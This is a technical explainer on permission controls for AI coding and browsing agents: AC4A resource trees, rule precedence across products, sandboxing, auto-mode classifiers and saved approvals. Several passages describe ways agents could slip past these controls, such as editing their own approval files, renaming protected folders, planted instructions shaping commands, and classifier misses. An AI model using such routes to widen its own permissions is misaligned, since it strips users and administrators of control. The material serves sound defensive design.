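A wildcard matches any name at one level of the tree. In a file system, `Directory(home)::Directory(?)::File(report.txt)` covers files called report.txt in the folders directly inside "home", but not in folders further down. An application can also offer several trees for the same data. A credit card's transactions might be grouped by month in one tree, while another lists the most recent few, so a user could let an agent see the last five purchases.

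The application also defines its actions. Most would have "read", "write" and "create", where "write" covers changing and deleting. A separate "create" action lets an agent add an event without being able to alter the others. A permission is a pair of a resource path and an action, such as (`Year(2026)::Month(October)`, read).

A rule can still easily grant more than intended. According to its comment, a sample rule in the project's code repository, reSHARMA's *AC4A*, lets an agent add new credit cards but not view existing ones. The rule grants "write" on every card, which under the paper's usual definition would also let the agent change or delete existing cards.

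In AC4A, a permission on a parent covers all its children, with no way to make an exception. To let an agent read all of October except the 15th, a user would have to grant the other 30 days one by one. Existing grants also cover anything the developer later adds under that parent. If the calendar starts storing working hours under each day, an agent that could read October's events can read October's working hours too.

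### How AC4A checks a call

AC4A intercepts each tool call and determines from the application which permissions would be enough for it. It checks each action separately, so a read grant can't count toward a write requirement. For each action, it starts with what the call needs and subtracts what each of the agent's grants for that action covers. It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

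In symbols, let h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>k</sub> be the resource paths the agent holds for an action, and let R be the set of needs still unmet:

R<sub>0</sub> = {need}

R<sub>i</sub> = the union of difference(n, h<sub>i</sub>) over every n in R<sub>i−1</sub>

allow if R<sub>k</sub> = ∅

Suppose the agent's only grant is to read October 2026, written `Year(2026)::Month(October)`, and it calls a tool to read the events of 15 October. The need is `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)`. The day lies within the month, so subtracting the grant from the need leaves nothing, and AC4A allows the call. Deleting an event on the same day requires "write". The agent has no write grants, so the whole need remains and AC4A refuses the call.

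Several grants can also combine to cover one request. A calendar may describe its events by time interval rather than by date. If the agent may read events from 09:00 to 13:00 and from 12:00 to 17:00, and it asks for all events from 10:00 to 16:00, neither grant covers the request alone, but the two together do.

| Grant subtracted | Time still needed |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10:00–16:00 |
| 09:00–13:00 | 13:00–16:00 |
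| 12:00–17:00 | Nothing |

AC4A allows the call, whereas a system that looked for a single matching entry would refuse it. The algorithm keeps a set of unmet needs because a grant can cover the middle of a need and leave both ends uncovered. For example, a grant for 12:00 to 13:00 would leave 10:00–12:00 and 13:00–16:00 of this request unmet.

AC4A has no built-in definition of a month or an interval, so each application supplies the function that subtracts what the agent has been granted from what a call needs. The check is sound, meaning that it never allows access nobody granted, as long as this function returns every part of the need that the grant doesn't cover. It may also return parts that the grant does cover. If a call needs three tags and the agent has a grant for one, the function may return the other two or all three. Returning all three can only cause an unnecessary refusal.

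Sharma and Grossman also give a simpler condition for soundness, that the function never returns anything outside the original need. This isn't sufficient, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and AC4A would then allow every call.

The result should also not depend on the order in which AC4A processes the grants. Exact subtraction guarantees this, but a cautious function may not. For example, a function might be able to trim only the start of an interval, and otherwise return the need unchanged unless the grant covers all of it. With the two grants in the order shown in the table, this function gives the same result as before. In the reverse order, the grant for 12:00–17:00 doesn't cover the start of the request, so the full 10:00–16:00 remains. The other grant then trims it to 13:00–16:00, and AC4A refuses the call. Both outcomes are sound, but a user would find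 it hard to work out why the same call succeeded one day and failed the next.

### What an application has to supply

An application that works with AC4A needs its resource trees, its actions, the subtraction function and a permission function. The permission function takes a call's name and arguments and returns permissions sufficient for that call. For a call that reads events from 1 January to 15 February, the function could list all 46 days or round up to the whole of January and February. Rounding up is safe, but AC4A would then refuse an agent that held permissions for exactly those 46 days.

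Rounding down is dangerous because AC4A cannot independently check what a call touches. If the function reports that a call needs January and the call also reads half of February, the agent sees events that nobody allowed it to see. The paper's sample calendar function is open to a similar mistake. It chooses the action by looking for words in the tool's name, with "reserve", "create" and "add" on one list and "update", "edit" and "modify" on another. It classes everything else as "read". A tool called `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission, although the paper gives deletion as an example of an action it trusts a calendar to classify as a write.

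The developer also has to decide what the function returns for a tool it doesn't recognise. Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring a broad permission, so that AC4A blocks the call unless the agent already has wide access.

### Web pages

Some agents work through a browser and click on the page. AC4A applies the same permissions to them by covering parts of the page. A configuration file links page elements to resources and actions. For example, it might link the calendar grid to reading a certain month, and the "Save" button to writing to the date shown in the form. The file can include instructions for getting the month or date from the page, since the same grid can show different months. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box marked with an X over every element the agent lacks permission for. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

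Any element not listed in the file stays visible and needs no permission. This is practical, because a page can have thousands of elements and most are headings, logos and menus. But it reverses the principle of refusing by default. If a website's designers change the page so that the file no longer matches the calendar grid, the agent can see the grid without permission.

Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, so users don't have to wait for each website to cooperate. They warn that files written by outsiders are fragile, and they consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's most significant practical limitation.

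### What the demonstrations showed

The paper tests AC4A in two demonstrations, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model. One is a game of tic-tac-toe in which the protected resource is the history of earlier games. With no permissions, the agent couldn't list the games. With "read" it could list them but not delete them, and adding "write" let it delete them too.

The other demonstration is a flight booking that uses Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The user gave the agent permission to read the calendar for June 2026, and AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights, but it couldn't book flight DL 1847 until the user granted "create" for that flight, and it couldn't read the credit card until the user allowed that too. The browser version enforced the same permissions and kept car rental offers covered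 because the user had granted access only to flights.

AC4A made the right decision in every case the paper describes. However, Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and wrote the permissions by hand. They don't report how often the system blocks legitimate work, how often a mapping is wrong, or whether ordinary users can choose suitable permissions. The repository lists more than 100 further test scenarios, but the paper gives no pass rate for them.

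The system treats the agent and its model as untrusted. It assumes that the application describes its calls correctly and keeps its data safe, and that the user grants the right permissions. Even if these assumptions hold, some information can leak. For example, an agent that may read only this week's events can see that a meeting is marked "weekly" and infer that it will also take place next week.

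AC4A can use a language model to turn a sentence such as "let it see my July schedule" into a formal permission for the user to review. In a mode called YOLO, the system creates and activates whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. The paper describes this mode as not secure at all and suitable only for experiments or keeping a record.

AC4A can't directly express a condition on an amount, such as "check out if the total is under $200". A developer would have to add "checkout under $200" to the tree as a separate kind of resource. The invoice agent's limit of £5,000 for a payment draft would need the same workaround, though it could be written directly as an argument limit. AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user grants "write" on a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later delete a different meeting on that date.

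### When a correct policy is lost in translation

A permission usually passes through several forms before a system enforces it. The user approves something in words, software stores it as a policy, another component issues a credential, and the service checks that credential. The restriction can be lost in this process even if each component works correctly.

Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The stored policy correctly names the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that covers sending mail in general. If the agent tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail service sends it, because the credential is genuine and covers sending mail. Gmail's scope for sending mail has this problem, since it can't specify a recipient. Something else has to enforce the restriction, such as a gateway that holds the credential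 and checks each message against the policy before passing it on.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) stands for the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks allow to happen. The function α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The credentials and checks must allow only what the user approved.

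In the mail example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, sending the summary to Alice. The credential allows any message to anyone, including the summary addressed to Bob. That message maps under α to "send the summary to Bob", which isn't in ⟦P⟧. The condition therefore fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it concerns what the controls allow, not what the agent has done. If the gateway checked only the recipient, the condition would still fail, since the agent could send Alice the company's ledger. Blocking some permitted messages doesn't violate the condition, though it prevents some useful work.

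Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the descriptions of what each tool does are in a simple enough formal language, α never understates an effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. For example, if the address in the policy is a mailing list that includes Alice and Bob, α must include both as recipients. For a policy such as "send it once", the check must consider whole sequences of actions, because each message on its own would be allowed.

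AC4A's permission function serves as α for tool calls. If it mistakenly describes a deletion as a read, the deletion appears to comply with a policy that allows only reading.

Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool should come with an "effect contract", a description of what the tool may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. Listing too many effects causes needless refusals, and omitting one allows unauthorized behaviour. Contracts also go out of date. If a summarising tool starts forwarding documents to an outside company, its name and arguments can stay the same, so every existing permission for it will still match.

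## How allow, ask and deny rules combine

A single tool call can match several rules. A company might let the invoice agent read its whole finance folder but forbid it to read the payroll folder inside, so a call to read a payroll file matches both rules. Products settle this conflict differently, so the same list of rules can allow a call in one product and block it in another.

Many agent products use three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets matching calls run without asking anyone, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule makes the software ask the user each time.

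### Three ways to settle a conflict

Suppose an administrator writes these rules, in this order:

1. Allow reading anything in Finance.
2. Deny reading anything in Finance/Payroll.
3. Allow reading Finance/Payroll/pay-dates.

| File the agent wants to read | Matching rules | Deny always wins | Most specific wins | First match wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance/invoice-881 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
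| Finance/Payroll/salaries | 1, 2 | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Finance/Payroll/pay-dates | 1, 2, 3 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

"Most specific wins" probably gives the results the administrator wanted, but it can't resolve a conflict when neither rule is more specific than the other. For example, one rule might allow reading PDF files anywhere in Finance, while another forbids reading anything in Payroll, which is inside Finance. A PDF in Payroll matches both rules, and neither is narrower than the other.

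"First match wins" exposes the salaries here because the broadest rule is at the top. It would give the same results as "most specific wins" if the rules were in reverse order. "First match wins" gives the administrator full control, but nobody can tell what a rule does without reading every rule above it. A broad allow rule added at the top cancels every deny rule below it.

If deny always wins, the order and specificity of the rules don't matter, and anyone can understand a deny rule without reading the others. But an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. To let the agent read the pay dates, the administrator has to move that file or replace rule 2 with narrower deny rules.

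The coding agent OpenCode reverses the order-based method. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule wins, so users put broad rules first and exceptions after them. OpenCode also places each agent's own rules after the global ones, so a global ban on a particular command doesn't apply to an agent whose own rules let it run any command.

### Claude Code's order

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic, it checks each tool call against deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny or ask rule.

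A rule names a tool and, usually, a pattern. In `Bash(git push *)`, Bash is the tool that runs typed commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. Here is a small set of rules, simplified from the format Claude Code uses:

```
deny   Bash(aws *)
ask    Bash(git push *)
allow  Bash(git *)
allow  Bash(aws s3 ls)
allow  Bash(npm test)
```

The `aws` commands control an Amazon cloud account, and `aws s3 ls` only lists what is in storage. The `git` commands manage versions of a project's code, and `git push` sends them to a shared server. The `npm` commands here test and publish a software package.

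| Call | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` | Allow `git *` | Runs |
| `git push origin main` | Ask `git push *`, allow `git *` | Asks the user |
| `aws s3 ls` | Deny `aws *`, allow `aws s3 ls` | Refused |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Allow `npm test`, for the first half only | No rule settles it |

The last call joins two commands. Claude Code checks them separately, and the call runs without a prompt only if both are allowed. A deny or ask rule applies to the whole call if either command matches it.

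The rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect while the deny rule exists. If the user deletes the deny rule, listing storage works, and other `aws` commands match no rule.

Some other products would treat these five rules differently. Docker's *Permissions* says that deny rules are checked first, then allow rules, then ask rules. The rule allowing all `git` commands would therefore let the agent push without asking, and Docker advises users to narrow or remove an allow rule wherever they want confirmation. OpenCode would apply the last matching rule in an equivalent list. That is an allow rule for both the push and the storage listing, so it would allow both. Someone who copies rules from one product to another can lose a safeguard without seeing an error.

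Claude Code also interprets some patterns more strictly for allow rules than for deny rules. For example, an allow rule covers a read through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

The general order has a few exceptions. A deny rule for files can exclude certain names, so a user can block every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exclusion must come after the rule it limits and be in the same settings file. Some built-in checks also override allow rules. For example, no allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory.

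### Rules from several files

Claude Code can take rules from five places: managed settings that an organisation deploys, command-line settings for one session, a project file shared by the team, a local project file for one person, and a user file that covers all of that person's projects. According to Anthropic, the highest-ranking source normally decides a setting's value, with managed settings at the top and the user file at the bottom. However, Claude Code combines the lists of permission rules from all these sources.

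Let A<sub>i</sub>, K<sub>i</sub> and D<sub>i</sub> be the calls that match the allow, ask and deny rules from source i. The calls that the rules let through without a question are:

(A<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ A<sub>n</sub>) − (K<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ K<sub>n</sub>) − (D<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ D<sub>n</sub>)

Adding an allow rule anywhere can enlarge this set but never shrink it. Suppose a user's general file allows `Bash(npm *)`, and the user later adds `Bash(npm test)` to one project's local file, intending to limit the agent to running tests there. The agent can still run every `npm` command in that project. To restrict it, the user has to delete the broad rule or add an ask or deny rule for the commands they want to restrict. The `/permissions` screen helps by listing every rule and the file it came from.

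A deny rule from any source blocks a call that another source allows. A developer therefore can't use an allow rule to override a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings. But developers can add permissions that the managed settings don't mention, unless the administrator configures Claude Code to ignore permission rules from outside those settings.

Someone else may have written a project's shared file, so Claude Code ignores its allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder. It applies the file's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

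Mods, add-ons that can answer permission checks themselves, are an exception to the rule that deny takes precedence. If a user has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. If the user has either, the call stays blocked by default.

### Cedar and errors in a rule

Cedar is an open-source language for access policies that Amazon uses in several products. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action, and there is no equivalent of "ask". Cedar decides each request in three steps:

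1. If any "forbid" policy matches, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if any "permit" policy matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

The order of Cedar policies doesn't affect the result. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that the designers proved this with automated reasoning, along with the rules that Cedar denies requests by default and that "forbid" overrides "permit".

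Amazon uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The sample policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Because Cedar refuses any call that no policy permits, this mistake only blocks a valid refund.

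A prohibition can have an exception, such as "forbid viewing private photos unless the viewer owns them". The exception grants nothing by itself, so the owner still needs a "permit" policy to see the photo.

If Cedar can't evaluate a policy, for example because the policy refers to a value missing from the request, it skips that policy and reports the error. Cedar's designers considered refusing the request instead, but they worried that an application running well with 100 policies might start refusing every request if a 101st contained an error.

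Cedar skips any policy it can't evaluate, so an error in a "forbid" policy can let through a request that the policy was meant to block. An error in a "permit" policy can only remove access. The blog One Cloud Please describes a "forbid" policy that depended on whether a call came through an administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the application omitted this value instead of setting it to "false", so Cedar skipped the policy and allowed the call under another one. A developer can prevent this by having the application refuse requests when Cedar reports an error. Cedar can also check policies in advance against a description of the application's data.

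The data company Redpanda made a different choice in its agent management system, which uses Cedar. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026) explains that an error in a "forbid" policy causes a refusal. This can block far more than intended. For example, if a policy meant to restrict agents with a certain tag reads the tag without first checking that it exists, the policy blocks every agent without the tag. Redpanda therefore rejects policies with that mistake when an administrator tries to save them.

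Redpanda also lets an administrator write a "forbid" policy for a general action such as "get", which will cover new types of resource as Redpanda adds them. A "permit" policy must name the type of resource, because otherwise a future update could extend the permission to things the administrator never considered.

### ServiceNow's two kinds of list

ServiceNow's access control lists offer a choice between these approaches. An Allow-If list grants access to people who meet its conditions, and others may still get access through another list. A Deny-Unless list refuses everyone who doesn't meet its condition, and no other list can override that refusal.

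Suppose one Allow-If list admits people with the "invoice processing" role to the invoice agent, and another admits finance managers. A person with either role can use the agent. If the administrator adds a Deny-Unless list that requires the "employee" role, an outside contractor with the "invoice processing" role can no longer use it.

A Deny-Unless list in ServiceNow specifies who is exempt from a prohibition, so it denies new people and roles by default. A deny rule in Claude Code instead lists what to block.

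### Text matching and sandboxing

Claude Code's rules for shell commands compare a pattern with the text the model wrote, but that text doesn't fully describe what a command will do. Two different commands can have the same effect, and a short command can start a program that does many other things. For example, the rule allowing `npm test` lets the agent run whatever the project's test files contain, and no rule checks each step the tests take.

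Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a folder applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to file commands it recognises, but not to a separate program that opens the files itself.

Anthropic recommends sandboxing for restrictions that must hold however a command is worded. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command and any program it starts can reach. It enforces these limits when a program tries to open a file or make a connection, so they don't depend on how the model phrased the command. Sandboxing therefore limits the resource itself rather than a tool's arguments (see Section 3).

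Rules are still needed with sandboxing because Claude Code's sandbox covers only typed commands and the programs they start, not other tools such as those on an MCP server. The sandbox also doesn't block unwanted changes in folders the agent is allowed to edit, and a sandboxed command can still delete the project's working directory. By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt. Users who need commands to stay sandboxed can turn off these retries.

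The sandbox can also replace a prompt to the user. Under the default settings, commands in the sandbox run without a prompt even if the user has an ask rule for the whole Bash tool. A more specific ask rule, such as the one for `git push`, still causes a prompt.

Text rules are still useful for an agent that generally cooperates. A rule that asks before `git push` will catch most pushes the user would want to review. The rule is much weaker protection if a planted instruction is directing the agent, because the attacker may have chosen the wording of the command.

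### When no rule matches

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default would mean refusing every call that no rule mentions. Cedar follows this principle, and so does Strands Agents, a toolkit that uses Cedar to check tool calls. Strands also gives the agent the reason for a refusal, and it refuses every call if it can't identify the user.

Coding agents often ask instead, because nobody can list in advance all the harmless commands that a programming task may need. A prompt is the default result in OpenCode. In Claude Code, the result depends on the permission mode, which the user can change during a session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, and these four treat the unsettled call `npm test && npm publish` differently:

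| Mode | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses it |
| `auto` | A second model reviews it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs |

Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs certain read-only commands without asking. The `dontAsk` mode suits automated jobs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt, so it refuses any call that matches an ask rule. In `bypassPermissions` mode, deny rules still block calls and ask rules still cause prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments.

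### How auto mode uses the rules

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over most of the user's decisions about individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team subscriptions in August. Auto mode has since become the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

The classifier reviews only what earlier checks leave unsettled. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

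1. It applies the deny, ask and allow rules.
2. It approves actions that only read information and most file edits within the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

With the five example rules, the agent can still commit code, must still ask before pushing, and still can't list the cloud storage. Only the command that includes `npm publish` goes to the classifier.

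With this order, a very broad allow rule would defeat the purpose of auto mode by approving actions before the classifier saw them. For example, `Bash(python*)` lets the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do. Claude Code therefore ignores such rules while auto mode is on. These include rules that allow every shell command, any program in a language such as Python, or the scripts that package managers run, and rules that let the agent start sub-agents without review. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply.

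The settings files don't change, and the broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Manual mode can therefore be less strict than auto mode for some commands. When a user with the Python rule switches from auto to Manual, the classifier stops reviewing Python programs, and they run without any review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. A narrow rule can also approve a harmful option that its author didn't expect. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for typed commands in auto mode, so that the classifier checks nearly every command. The agent then has to wait for more reviews. According to *Auto Mode*, Qwen Code, another coding agent, similarly applies specific rules before its own classifier and sets aside allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

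The classifier has its own instructions, which administrators and users write in plain language. Unlike the permission rules, these instructions let an "allow" entry override most prohibitions. A developer's "allow" entry can override a prohibition that the organisation added, unless the organisation marked it as "hard". A user can also lift an ordinary prohibition by clearly requesting the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history on the shared server.

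The classifier also takes account of restrictions the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Claude Code doesn't save these as rules, so the classifier has to find them in the conversation each time. A restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule if they need a guarantee.

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, to make the classifier harder to manipulate. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code refuses the action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

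The classifier can still miss dangerous commands; in one of Anthropic's tests it blocked 89% of them. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings, which takes effect before the call reaches the classifier. A deny rule that works by matching a command's text still needs a sandbox as a backup.

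## How an approval becomes a saved permission

Claude Code creates many of its allow rules when a user clicks "don't ask again". How much each rule allows depends on which details of the command it includes and where Claude Code saves the rule.

### One click in Claude Code

Suppose a developer in Manual mode asks the agent to check that a program still works, and the agent tries to run `npm test`. No rule covers the command, so Claude Code shows a prompt. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt contains the command and a short description ("Run the test suite"). The developer can refuse the command, allow it once, allow it and change to auto mode, or allow it and stop Claude Code from asking about `npm test *` in future.

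If the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code runs the tests and adds an entry to a settings file:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
}
```

The entry keeps the tool and the first two words of the command. It has no fields for the task, the description, the date or the name of the person who approved it. The developer can't add a reason either, because Claude Code accepts a comment with a plain "Yes" or "No" but not with an option that saves a rule.

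The asterisk makes the rule broader than the command the developer approved:

| Later command | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | Yes |
| `npm test -- login` | Yes, because the asterisk stands for any further text |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Yes, because Claude Code ignores `timeout` and a few similar wrappers |
| `npm test > results.txt` | Yes, but Claude Code separately checks whether the agent may write to the file |
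| `devbox run npm test` | No, because `devbox` isn't one of the wrappers it ignores |
| `npm run build` | No |

Claude Code writes the rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the top folder of the git repository. The rule then applies to every later session in the repository, including sessions in any extra working copies that git links to it. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.211 kept this file in the folder where the session started. Claude Code still does that on Windows and outside a repository.

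With the newer location, developers don't have to approve the same command in each subfolder, but each approval also covers more. A repository often contains several packages, and `npm test` can run a different script in each one. A developer who approves the tests for one package therefore approves them for all the others, including packages that colleagues add later.

The rule doesn't affect those colleagues' own sessions. When Claude Code creates the file, it configures git to ignore it, so the file stays out of the shared project. Cloud sessions don't receive the file either.

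How long an approval lasts depends on the tool. Claude Code's *Configure permissions* lists approvals to run commands or fetch pages from a particular website as permanent, and approvals to edit files as lasting until the session ends. If the developer approves the tests and some edits on Monday and starts a new session on Tuesday, the agent can run the tests without asking but has to ask before its first edit. The difference is a little odd, since a shell command can change files too.

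### Compound commands and one-time prompts

Suppose the agent next proposes `npm test && npm publish`. The saved rule covers only `npm test`, so Claude Code asks again. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for `npm publish` alone, because it stores a separate rule for each part of a command that still needs approval.

The `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. The developer therefore approved publishing a package only if it passed its tests, but the new rule lets the agent publish without running tests.

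One click can save up to five rules this way. These can include a rule that lets the agent read a folder outside the project, which Claude Code adds if part of the command moves to that folder.

Some prompts offer only a one-time approval. Claude Code includes the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. For example, a general rule can't approve `watch`, which runs another command repeatedly, or a `find` command that deletes what it finds. To stop those prompts, a developer can sometimes write a rule for the exact command by hand. When Claude Code saves a file path that contains an asterisk or a square bracket, it marks those characters as ordinary text so that the rule doesn't match other files.

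Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Tool Permissions* describes two kinds of lasting approval, one for a whole tool and one for a pattern. If Zed can't extract a safe pattern from a command, it offers lasting approval only for the whole tool. A user who is tired of approving a complicated command may therefore end up allowing every command. For tools from MCP servers, Zed offers only the tool-level choice.

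### What eight coding agents store

In *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the source code of eight coding agents, not including Claude Code. For each agent, they started where the software decides whether to ask the user and traced the decision back to the click or setting behind it. To test their reading of the code, they created approvals in the normal way, then changed one detail of the action at a time and checked whether the agent asked again. Six of the eight releases were from late August or September 2026, Continue's was from June, and Aider's was a year old.

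| Agent | What it stores | What a later action must match | Does it survive later tasks and sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Allow rule in `default.rules` | The first words of the command | Yes, in every project |
| Gemini CLI | Allow rule in `auto-saved.toml` | The command's root, such as `chmod` | Yes |
| goose | Allow rule in `permission.yaml` | The name of the tool | Yes |
| OpenCode | Allow rule | The exact command | Yes, within the project |
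| Cline | A setting | A type of action, such as one the user has enabled | The setting applies until someone changes it |
| Continue | A setting | The policy for the tool | The setting applies until someone changes it |
| OpenHands | A temporary allow | Not specified | Only within the same conversation |
| Aider | A refusal | The same question | No approval to reuse |

The same approval can therefore permit much more in one agent than in another. If a user permanently approves `python3 runner.py`, Codex can store both words, Gemini CLI stores `python3`, and goose stores only the name of its shell tool. Codex would still need approval to run a different Python file, but Gemini CLI could run any Python file, and goose any shell command, without further approval.

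Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, isn't always that precise. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, its stored rule contained only `python3`, which is as broad as Gemini CLI's. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex may suggest the prefix itself, and advises users to review it carefully before accepting. The choice of prefix matters more because an allow rule in Codex doesn't only skip the approval question, but also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex keeps the rule in the user's home folder, so it applies even to projects the user hadn't opened when they approved it.

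When Google's Gemini CLI saves an approval, it keeps only the command's root and drops everything after it. A user who approves `chmod 644 note.txt` is letting everyone on the computer read one note. But the saved rule covers any `chmod` command, so the agent could later run `chmod 777` on a payroll file and let everyone change it.

Gemini CLI records the mode in which the user gave the approval. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, an approval from the default mode also applies in more permissive modes but not in the read-only planning mode. An approval given in planning mode applies in all modes, because the designers treat it as a deliberate choice to trust the tool everywhere.

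When a user permanently approves one harmless command, goose puts the entire shell tool on the "always allow" list. This conflicts with goose's *Managing Tool Permissions*, which recommends asking before system commands and reserving "Always Allow" for safe, read-only operations.

OpenCode used to keep an "always" approval only for the rest of the session. The release that Zhang and colleagues examined kept it for the project and matched the exact command. According to the version 2 documentation, OpenCode still keeps approvals for the project but usually saves only the beginning of a shell command, so approving `git status --short` may save `git status *`. Each tool supplies its own pattern, and some supply a bare asterisk, which covers everything the tool can do.

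Cline and Continue rely on settings that a user chooses in advance. Cline also has a software kit for building agents, separate from the product in the table. According to Cline's *Permission Handling*, any tool without a policy in the kit runs without approval, so if a developer forgets to list a tool, the agent has full use of it.

Ending approvals with the session avoids most of these problems, but users have to answer the same questions again. GitLab's coding assistant, Duo, works this way. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposed saving approvals to a file so that users wouldn't "start from scratch every session", but GitLab has paused the work.

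### Keeping the agent out of its own rules

An agent that can edit its own saved approvals can give itself more permissions. It might do so because it is following a planted instruction or because a refusal is blocking its task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that software should save approvals only in a file that the model can't write to in any mode, and should show the user what an approval covers before saving it. On a phone screen too small to show this, "always allow" should count as a one-time approval.

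This is difficult on a personal computer because the agent's commands normally run under the user's own account. The operating system's access control list for the file lets that account change it, and doesn't distinguish the user from the agent. The agent's software therefore has to block the agent itself, and Joshi describes several routes it must cover:

- **File tools and shell commands.** Joshi's test tries to write to the file with both, in every mode, and every attempt must fail.
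- **Renaming a folder.** A sandbox usually protects a path, such as `settings/approvals`. If the agent can rename `settings`, it can put a new folder with its own approvals in the same place. The sandbox should therefore also stop the agent from creating, renaming or removing the file and the folders above it.
- **Commands that change settings.** A scheduled task could include a command that adds an allow rule. The software should refuse such commands when nobody is present.
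- **The program's own interface.** A request to change the rules should succeed with the user's credentials and fail with the agent's.

Joshi developed these rules while building Crewroom, a desktop program for running agents. Crewroom passed the test of writing to the file, and in a separate check it blocked an agent's attempt to change its settings. However, it failed a broader requirement that refusals of changes to protected files come before any mode, add-on or approval, and Joshi gives no details of that failure. Nobody outside the project reviewed Crewroom or repeated the tests, so the tests are more useful as a checklist for other developers than as evidence that a product is secure.

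Under Joshi's stricter rule for approvals that let a command run outside the sandbox, an approval should match only that exact command, character for character. Crewroom passed this test too. Codex's rules are looser, since an approved prefix lets a command run outside the sandbox with any arguments after the prefix.

Claude Code doesn't meet Joshi's standard in every mode. It protects the `.claude` folder, which holds the saved approvals, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it lets the agent write there without a prompt. An allow rule added by the agent makes little difference in that mode, where most actions already run freely, but the rule would still be in the file when the user returned to Manual mode. Claude Code also reloads its permission rules when the file changes, so a new rule can take effect without a restart. As a safeguard, this file can't set auto or `bypassPermissions` as the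 starting mode.

Someone could add a `settings.local.json` file to a repository to get Claude Code to treat its rules as the user's own. Claude Code therefore checks whether git tracks the file. If it does, the file's allow rules take effect only after the user trusts the project, like those in the project's shared file. Codex similarly loads a project's rules only if the user trusts the project.

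Administrators can use a separate account to protect their policies. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI reads the standard folder for company-wide policies only if the system's administrator account, root, owns it and no other account can write to it. This prevents an agent running under an employee's account from changing those policies. But if someone sets the folder's permissions incorrectly, Gemini CLI ignores everything in it, including the company's prohibitions.

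### The same record in a server application

A company's invoice system needs to store permissions for many people and agents, so its developers would normally put them in a database table. Each row is one grant. Here is a possible row for the invoice agent:

| Field | Example | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Role: invoice processing | Checking and review |
| Resource | Payment queue, North subsidiary | Checking and review |
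| Actions | Read, create | Checking and review |
| Conditions | Drafts of up to £5,000 | Checking and review |
| Expires | End of 31 March 2027 | Checking and review |
| Withdrawn on | Empty | Checking and review |
| Granted by | Head of finance | Review |
| Granted on | 1 December 2026 | Review |
| Reason | Clear the year-end invoices | Review |
| Original request | Draft of £1,240 to one supplier | Review |
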